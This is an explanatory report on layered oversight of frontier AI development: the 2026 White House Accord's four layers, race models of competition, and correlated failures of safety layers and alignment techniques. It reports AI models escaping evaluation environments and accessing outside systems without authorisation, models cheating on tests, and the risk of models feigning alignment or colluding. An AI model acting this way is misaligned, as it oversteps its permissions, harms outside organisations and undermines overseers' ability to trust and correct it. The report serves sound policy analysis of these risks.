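# Layered oversight of AI development under commercial pressure

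## What does layered oversight of AI development consist of?

In layered oversight of AI development, several layers of oversight cover the same work, so that one can catch a danger another has missed. A layer is any person, body or technical system that can detect a danger in a model or its development and can report it, correct it or stop the work. Examples include monitoring software, a board of directors, an outside testing firm and a government agency. The work they oversee is done by frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

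Banks, airlines and nuclear power stations relied on layered oversight long before AI companies did. If each check misses different dangers, few dangers get past them all. That assumption is shaky because a single cause can disable several layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

In September 2026, six companies and the US president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a short document that describes four such layers. It omits several important ones, but it is the closest thing the industry has to a shared description of layered oversight.

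### From training to release

Developing a new model starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict vast amounts of text and other data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The run takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Engineers save copies of the model during the run and can test them, so they can discover a worrying ability, such as skill at breaking into computers, before the run ends. Stopping at this stage is technically easy but very expensive.

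In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Much of a model's alignment, the degree to which it acts as its developers intend, develops at this stage. Some unwanted behavior also develops. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. Staff who read samples of the model's work may notice the cheating.

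Another layer is evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. One kind measures whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon; another puts it in a tempting situation and records whether it lies or oversteps its instructions. When models can act on their own, testing them can itself cause harm, even before a public release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases, all reported by Anthropic, in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

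Before release, the developer adds safeguards, which are technical measures that block, limit or flag harmful behaviour or use. A typical safeguard is a second, smaller model that scans users' requests for signs of weapons work. Someone then compares the evaluation results with the company's safety framework, which sets out publicly the protections each dangerous capability requires, and decides whether to release the model. After release, the company can monitor how people use the model, close accounts, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, because anyone can copy them and keep running it.

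### The Accord's four layers

President Donald Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Nvidia differs from the other companies because its main business is selling AI chips, not training frontier models. The document is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the title Duball uses in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

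In the Accord, "super intelligence" refers to AI broadly, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. On the same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The commitments therefore apply to the models that companies train and sell today, not only to future systems more intelligent than people.

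The first layer is internal controls. According to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, companies will monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as the named areas. They will also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clause that Mascellino connects with the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The engineers who run these controls are closest to the work, but they also tend to answer to the managers who want the model finished.

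Next, each company is to "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. The word "empower" leaves the team's powers largely undefined. A company could plausibly claim to have complied whether it let the team read every log and bypass managers to reach the board, or only gave it a quarterly meeting.

The external layer is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" with whom the company will "partner", which means the company chooses its own auditor. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a developer that sets a low standard can pass the audit by meeting it. How much the auditor learns depends on access, which could be a few days with a finished model or the continuing, employee-like access given to an embedded evaluator,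 an outside reviewer who works within the company.

The last layer is an "independent committee of the board of directors". It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and is meant to make sure that the company deals with the problems they find. This layer has the most power of the four because a board can dismiss a chief executive. It also has the least first-hand knowledge, since directors meet only at intervals and depend on what other people choose to report to them.

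The Accord does not expressly give any of the four layers the power to halt a training run or hold back a release. The companies promise to monitor, assess, oversee and remediate. A board committee may well have the power to stop a launch, but that power would come from company law and the company's own rules.

### The layers it leaves out

Shareholders are a further layer of oversight beyond the board. They normally elect the directors, and large investors can refuse to put in more money. But they are unreliable overseers of AI development because they usually focus on their financial return.

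Regulators are the first overseers mentioned here that the company does not choose. A regulator can demand documents, test a model or forbid a practice only where a statute authorizes it, and the Accord authorizes none of these.

Courts usually act after a danger has hurt someone who can sue, though they can also order a company to stop what it is doing. Lawsuits can make internal documents public. A company that knows this has a reason to take written warnings seriously, but also a reason to discourage people from writing them.

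Staff who speak up are another layer of oversight. Engineers and safety researchers often know about a problem before any committee does, but they lack a way to make anyone act. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, oversight failed in that case after staff had already detected the problem.

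Individual companies and countries vary, but the usual arrangements look like this:

| Layer | What it can see | What it can stop | Who appoints it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Training runs, test results, live use | A request or an account; a training run if managers agree | Management | The company |
| Internal checking team | Whatever logs and reports the company opens to it | Nothing, unless management or the board gives it a veto | Management, sometimes with the board | The company |
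| External auditor | Whatever its contract allows | Nothing directly; it can refuse a favourable opinion | The company | The company |
| Board committee | Reports from the other layers | A release or a budget, usually through the full board | The board, whose members shareholders usually elect | The company |
| Owners | Company accounts and what they negotiate | Directors' re-election, new funding | Nobody; they buy in | Themselves |
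| Regulators | What the law lets them demand | Whatever a statute lets them forbid | Government | Taxpayers, sometimes industry fees |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties bring | Conduct, by court order | Government or voters | Taxpayers and the parties |
| Staff who speak up | Daily work, often early | Nothing alone; they can alert others | Nobody | Themselves, in risk to their careers |

The last column shows that the company pays for all four of the Accord's layers, which makes them look less varied. They can still be useful, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and those audits do catch problems. But financial auditors work under licensing rules, legal liability and public standards that took decades to build, and the Accord provides an auditor without them.

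The table also shows that most of the people who could spot a problem in their daily work cannot stop a launch, and that those with the power to stop one usually learn of the problem from a report. A layered system therefore depends on how its layers communicate, including who must tell whom, how soon, and whether a manager can delay or withhold the message.

### Three lines of defence, and the difference between oversight and control

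The Accord resembles a scheme from corporate risk management called "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors set out a standard version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. In a bank, for example, the traders who take risks have the first duty to manage them. A risk and compliance department sets limits and monitors whether the traders keep to them. Internal auditors examine both groups and report to the board. They do not run anything they audit, so they never have to judge their own work.

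At a frontier developer, the engineers who train and deploy models correspond to a bank's traders. The Accord's internal team is harder to place. Its duty to see that problems get fixed resembles the risk department's job, but the passage on the board committee refers to "internal and external auditors and evaluators", which suggests that the drafters had internal audit in mind. They may have meant one team to do both jobs. That would cost less, but the team would then be assessing fixes it had ordered itself, which a bank avoids by keeping the two functions separate. The Accord goes further than the bank scheme in making an outside auditor a standing layer, whereas the Institute's model places external auditors beyond its three lines.

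The scheme is based on a distinction between operational control and oversight. Operational control is the power to choose what to train, which safeguards to install and when to launch. Oversight is the power to examine those choices with some independence and to challenge them. For example, an engineer who switches on a filter against weapons requests is exercising control, while a colleague who samples the requests that got through and tells the board how many there were is exercising oversight.

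The two can overlap. Software that flags a suspicious request and also blocks it does both. A committee that can veto releases is another mixed case, since it has that power without running any of the day-to-day work. The distinction is still useful because it explains two common ways oversight goes wrong. Overseers may start to manage the work and lose the distance that made their judgement useful, or they may have no way to affect decisions and become advisers, whatever their title.

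### What "priority for human welfare" can mean

A company that claims to put human welfare ahead of speed and profit may have legally bound itself to do so, adopted a rule that can delay a release, or done nothing beyond making the claim.

The legal version is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one. The law doesn't require directors to put the public purpose first, so they can give great weight to returns and still comply.

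A safety framework, such as Anthropic's September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, can require a company to hold back a model that shows a listed dangerous capability until the matching protections are ready. Such a rule has a specific effect at a specific time, which a broad legal purpose may not. Its weakness is that the company that wrote it can change it.

The Accord belongs with the stated values. Its signatories call each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and say the work should earn the trust of customers and the public, but they do not rank safety above anything else.

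A rule, a legal purpose and a stated value have different effects when a safety concern conflicts with a launch date. A rule requires the launch to wait. A legal purpose leaves the decision to directors, who must be able to defend it, while a stated value leaves managers to do what seems best to them at the time. Such conflicts are likely wherever there is commercial pressure to develop faster or more cheaply. That pressure comes from customers, rivals that move quickly, investors who expect a return, and the money and computing power that safeguards require.

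### The argument over the Accord

The Accord is voluntary, and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It sets no deadline for building the layers and no penalty for a company that never builds them. Trump called it "morally binding", a phrase quoted in the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. He also said it was "almost like a constitution" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

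The best thing about the Accord is its speed. A statute would have needed drafts, hearings and votes in Congress, while the Accord needed only seven signatures, and it came during what Basu describes as the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. It also helps that all six companies accepted it. Amodei, whom Basu describes as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, signed the same text as competitors who do not share that view. Having signed, none of them can easily tell a legislator that outside audits or board committees are unreasonable in principle. Juan Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees promise in self-regulation itself. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

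Supporters can also present the Accord as a basis for law. Its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the White House as weighing that step. However, Duball interprets the signing as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A voluntary pact can lead to a statute or become the reason nobody writes one, and those present already disagreed about which this was. Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

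Critics object to both the pact's content and its lack of force. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Wheeler (2026) argues that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The pact's wording supports this argument, because much depends on how the companies interpret "empower", "partner" and "as intended". The signatories could address much of that objection without any new law, because they also agreed to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. Detailed common standards would give an auditor a firmer basis for testing than each company's own intentions.

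The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary self-regulation needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. Standards would not answer that objection. The signatories imply that the market will provide the enforcement. Zuckerberg stressed at the White House the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, and Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned." A developer whose models break into other people's systems will presumably lose customers, but customers can reward only the safety they can observe. Under the Accord, auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to disclose those findings to the public, a regulator or the other signatories. Until something went wrong, customers would therefore have little way to tell whether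 a company had let its controls lapse.

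## Why would competition weaken oversight that companies say they want?

The six companies that signed the Accord said they wanted internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to check their work. Most of them are rivals, and every check takes time, staff or chips that a company could otherwise use to get ahead. A company can sincerely want the whole industry to be careful and still fall behind if it is the only careful one. Economists call this a collective action problem. Everyone in a group would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do.

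Some employees and executives of AI companies have described this pressure themselves. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, shared the preference but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

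### Two labs and one prize

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profits from leading the market. Each can be careful and let its safety team finish its work, or it can be hasty. If they take equal care, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a hasty lab beats a careful one 80% of the time. The risk of disaster is 1% if both are careful, 6% if one is hasty and 11% if both are hasty. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each lab 100. These figures are invented for illustration.

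When both labs are careful, each has a 99% chance of avoiding disaster and then an even chance of the prize, which is worth 49.5. Subtracting 1 for the 1% chance of losing 100 leaves an expected payoff of 48.5. The same sum gives the other payoffs:

| Expected payoff to a lab | If its rival is careful | If its rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 48.5 | 12.8 |
| If it is hasty | 69.2 | 33.5 |

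A lab earns 20.7 more from haste than from care in either column, so both labs choose haste and earn 33.5 each. They would have earned 48.5 each if both had chosen care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither lab is reckless or ignorant of the danger. A safety team that asks for more time is asking its employer to give up 20.7, whether or not the rival lab's safety team also gets more time.

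Care would be a lab's better choice only if a disaster would make it lose more than about 514, over five times the prize. Haste adds 25.7 to the lab's expected winnings but also adds five percentage points to the risk of disaster, so 5% of the loss must exceed 25.7. Few companies could lose that much, because they would go bankrupt first.

The answer also depends on how much speed improves a lab's chance of winning. If a hasty lab beat a careful one less than about 58% of the time, care would be the better choice even at the original cost of 100. People who disagree about whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore disagree about the numbers. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong that disputes the label, lets readers enter their own estimates of the probability of doom.

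### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

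A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that slightly reduces its safety raises its chance of winning by the reduction divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The reduction also adds a risk of disaster, but the team causes that disaster only if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(e × n), capped at complete safety. Adding teams therefore lowers safety, because each team becomes less likely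 to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster, while the advantage it gets from reducing safety stays the same.

With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because it lets teams see when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak has reason to make up the difference by cutting safety. If all capabilities are public, the leader also knows how close the second team is. At maximum enmity, the second team loses nothing by abandoning safety entirely, so the leader can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety level to the size of its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore has a safety level of 0.3 and runs a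 70% risk of disaster.

Both results have exceptions. Extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

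The model assumes a single winner and a single moment of choice, but several companies now sell frontier models side by side and release new ones every few months. Its finding about more teams has held up better than its finding about knowledge. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and finds that splitting a fixed pool among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed.

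### Why a pledge to slow down would not hold

A newer model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), addresses the Accord directly. It covers three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

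Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people to each dangerous model for longer. A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out the stakes of all three. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and each year of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Gan measures the benefit of delay by the "value of a month", which is how much one more month reduces the total hazard (the monthly danger summed over the whole period). A lab keeps slowing down as long as this value exceeds a hurdle. If the three labs acted as one, the hurdle would be the monthly discount rate, r, which is 0.25%. For a lab in a race, the hurdle is N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π, where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

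N multiplies the discount rate because each lab counts only its own loss from a catastrophe that would ruin all of them. The rest of the formula is the reward for taking the prize from another lab, which gains the industry as a whole nothing. With three labs, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, almost all of it due to the contest for the prize. That is 33 times what the hurdle would be if the labs acted together.

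| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% each | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for each rival | 57% |
| Three labs race, with safety research raised to 25% | 75% each | 54% |
| A common rule that may delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months | 7.7% each | 47% |
| A common rule with no such limit | 0.06% each | 6% |

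The last of these arrangements stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. If all three labs pledged to follow it, another month of delay at that pace would remove only 0.25% of hazard, far below the 8.3% a racing lab requires before it will wait. Every lab would gain by speeding up again, and would gain most if the others kept their word. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge on speed therefore fails even when every signatory prefers the outcome it describes. If only one lab keeps the pledge, the risk still falls from 75% to 57%, but that is only about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the same restraint binds all three.

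The Accord does not contain even a pledge on speed. Its audits concern safety work, so Gan asks what would happen if they led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but the labs would also raise the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%, which is all that remains. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would leave a risk of about 4%.

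Safer research makes the labs race faster because each month of delay then removes less danger, while the reward for arriving early is unchanged. Gan finds the same effect when safety research becomes more productive at no extra cost. If it yields 25% more knowledge, the risk falls from 75% to 66%, whereas it would fall to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed. Across the cases Gan tested, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

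This criticism of the Accord is weaker than it may seem, because Gan models how much safety research the labs do but leaves out monitoring and oversight. The equations don't include, for example, an auditor who finds that a model is hacking other organisations' systems and persuades the board to hold it back.

The figures also depend heavily on Gan's assumptions, so the direction of the results is more believable than their size. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the hurdle for a racing lab falls to 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the model is not evidence that real labs race that hard. Each lab in the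 model must choose one level of spending for the entire period. The model also leaves customers' payments out of the labs' goals, although real companies have good reason to keep chips free for paying customers.

### Harm to others, and the money at stake

The labs in these models fear disaster for their own sake, but many of the harms AI can do fall on people who have no connection with the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes this as a market failure, in which the cost of developing a product does not include all the costs it imposes on society. Its example is an AI system used to make intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that never appears in the developer's accounts. Companies have even less reason to spend on prevention if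 the harm is spread across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace.

In the two-lab example, suppose a disaster also costs outsiders 10,000. When both labs are hasty instead of careful, the outsiders' expected loss rises from 100 to 1,100. The increase is ten times the prize, but it has no effect on either lab's choice.

Bengio and colleagues describe two further failures. A company that delays a release for more testing can lose market share to less cautious competitors, and governments that regard AI as strategically important face a similar choice between speed and safety. It is also unclear whether existing liability law can make companies pay for the damage their AI systems cause. Several parties share responsibility for a system, including the developer, the firm that builds an application on the model and the user, and victims may struggle to show which design decision hurt them.

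Large investments increase the pressure. According to Bengio and colleagues, a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. By February 2026, developers had announced that they would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. They commit this money before knowing what their models will earn, so a delay can be expensive even if no rival takes advantage of it.

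The hoped-for returns are even larger. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic boasted of a $30 trillion total addressable market while preparing to sell shares to the public. A total addressable market is all the spending a company could in principle compete for, which is much more than it expects to earn, but the figure indicates the scale of returns that investors have been told to imagine.

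A bigger prize can draw companies into a race that they expect to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below that size, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Similarly, in the two-lab example, if each lab would lose 450 in a disaster, both would still choose haste and expect to lose 5 each, because a lab that switched to care on its own would expect to lose about 8.

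### Rivals that can watch and respond

The two-lab example and the older race model both assume that everyone chooses only once, which is their most doubtful assumption. Real companies watch each other for years and can change speed at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines what difference this makes. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while a safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but if either goes above it, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

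The result depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how much profit it brings. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed. If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these limits, either a safe pace or constant racing can be an equilibrium.

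In one example, the hazard is 0.9, between the limits of 0.5 and 1. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if the rival then keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. If both firms instead expect each other to keep to the safe pace from then on, pacing is better for both. Only the firms' expectations differ between the two cases. In this middle range, companies need assurance about each other more than a penalty, which is a more hopeful conclusion than Gan's.

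Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster, the danger is greater, and firms are more patient and more open about their internal capabilities. A firm that can hide its newest model for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowledge is dangerous, because the teams in their model can use information only to decide how much risk to take. When rivals can respond, they can use the same information to punish a firm that breaks away, so a firm that expects to be caught has less reason to try. Outside evaluators who see unreleased models could therefore help companies restrain each other, if rivals learn some of what the evaluators find.

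Fudenberg and Koh also make favourable assumptions: there are only two firms, both know how great the danger is, and safety advances at the same rate however little they spend on it. Even then, if safety is far enough behind at the start, the leader races forever. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops cannot start again, they add doubt about whether the rival is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can also backfire, because each firm wants to see the other stop first.

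*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence of how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

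The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent having just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both patterns came from exploratory analysis done after the original predictions had failed. In the experiment, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone, and the participants had no boards or safety teams to restrain them. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that a company will react more to a rival's latest release than to its own estimate of the danger.

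### The race to the top

Amodei accepts much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his September essay calling for slower development, he warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, in which competition lowers safety standards. But he also believes competition can raise them. He calls this a race to the top and presents it as the reason for founding Anthropic.

The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), gives the fullest account of how safety practices spread between competing companies. A company develops and publishes a safety technique so that others can adopt it. It becomes known for some responsible practice, and people choose to work there because of it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much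 more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said so. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

In the two-lab example, this amounts to adding a reward for care. The reward would have to be worth more than 20.7, about a fifth of the prize, to offset what a lab loses by being careful. The same threshold applies if the reward is talent or customers who leave the hasty lab for the careful one. Skilled researchers are scarce enough that gaining them could be worth that much, especially if losing them would also slow the hasty lab. The theory's main strength is that it does not require companies to be unselfish.

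For competition to reward a safety practice, recruits, customers or journalists must be able to see the practice and care enough to act on it. They can easily see a published safety framework, but not an extra month for the safety team. Rivals must also be unable to get the same credit by announcing the practice and then neglecting it. Becoming "much more interested" in a practice does not mean a company has committed money or time to it.

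The evidence partly supports the theory of a race to the top on safety. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures. A race to the top could explain this, but so could the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a joint pledge that many of those developers had signed. There is little evidence so far on how well the measures work in the long term.

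Critics doubt that good intentions will survive success. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (April 2026) cites Google's "don't be evil" and other founding mottos that lost their force under growth and competition, though it recommends holding idealists to their ideals over cynicism. Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

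Amodei himself raises the hardest problem for the theory. The April essay describes the race to the top as building the most powerful AI first so that a safety-conscious lab can set the norms. Amodei rejects that reading, saying the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Yet he also says that it works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that follows the strategy has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to keep up with its fastest rival.

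Amodei's proposals suggest he thinks a company can lead by example only on some safety measures. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting embedded evaluators, which other companies can also do without falling far behind. But Amodei asks for coordination across the industry to limit the speed of development, and he says some of that coordination will need government support.

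## Do several layers protect better than one?

Competition gives a company reasons to hurry, but several layers of oversight may protect it when any one of them is weak. Engineers call this defence in depth. A nuclear power station, for example, has equipment that seldom fails, instruments that detect faults, and emergency plans in case both fail.

In the best-known image of layered protection, the psychologist James Reason compared each barrier to a slice of Swiss cheese, with the holes as its weaknesses. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that in this model the holes open and close at random, and a hazard causes harm only when holes in every slice line up. The image spread so widely that the safety expert Ronald Westrum recalled a conference where six speakers in a row showed it.

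According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, Reason distinguished active failures, which are errors or violations by frontline workers, from latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed designs. Latent failures are especially dangerous for layered oversight because one management decision can weaken several layers. If a company brings a launch forward, it may cut its evaluations short, give its auditor less time and brief its board in a hurry. An accident is then much more likely than if the layers failed independently.

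### When layers weaken together

Suppose four layers each miss 10% of dangers. If the layers are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the others more likely, all four miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of dangers, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that 10% of cases involve a commercially urgent release, and that each layer misses half of the dangers in those cases and about 5.6% in the rest. Each layer still misses 10% on average, so someone who tested the layers one at a time would see no difference. But all four miss together once in 16 times in urgent cases, compared with about once in 105,000 in the other cases. Overall, all four fail about once in 160 times, more than 60 times as often as independent layers would. Almost all of those failures happen in urgent cases.

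This is a common-cause failure even though the cause doesn't disable any layer completely, because it weakens them all on the same occasions.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, covers the simpler case of a common cause that always makes both barriers fail. The chance that both fail is q + (1 − q) × a × b, where q is the chance of the common cause, and a and b are the barriers' separate chances of failing without it. If a and b are both 1 in 100 and the barriers are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. A common cause with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring raises that to about 1 in 900.

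The example of the urgent release also shows which extra layers are worth having:

| Layers | How often all of them miss a danger |
|---|---|
| Four independent layers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Four layers that urgency weakens | 1 in 160 |
| Five layers that urgency weakens | 1 in 320 |
| Three layers that urgency weakens, and one that always misses 10% | 1 in 790 |

Four layers are still far better than one, which would miss 1 danger in 10. But a fifth layer of the same kind only halves the risk, whereas it would cut the risk tenfold if all the layers were independent. Making one of the existing four immune to urgency reduces the risk more than adding a fifth, even if that layer's average accuracy stays the same. A layer immune to urgency could miss 49% of dangers and still reduce the risk as much as one that misses 10% on average but misses more under pressure.

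### Do safety techniques share weaknesses?

Layers can fail together because of commercial urgency, but also because they work in similar ways. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven techniques for making AI models behave as intended and examined which of seven conditions could make each one fail.

A safety technique may fail if it has a high "safety tax", meaning that developers would have to give up more money or performance than they are willing to. It may also fail if AI ability grows very rapidly or to an extreme degree, if models learn early in training to feign good behaviour, if AI systems collude, or if narrow training causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Failure is also possible if judging a piece of work is nearly as hard as doing it, or if a model draws the wrong general lesson from its safety training.

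| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
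| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside the model that correspond to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. But they are nearly useless as backups for one another, because all five conditions that could defeat human feedback could also defeat the other two. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because only one condition could defeat both: a model learning the wrong general lesson from safety training. However, Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration of debate in a leading general-purpose model.

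Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory. They assess whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely that is, and some of their judgements are shaky. For instance, their summary table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they allow in the text that it may be prone to both. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and evaluation, which may have different weaknesses.

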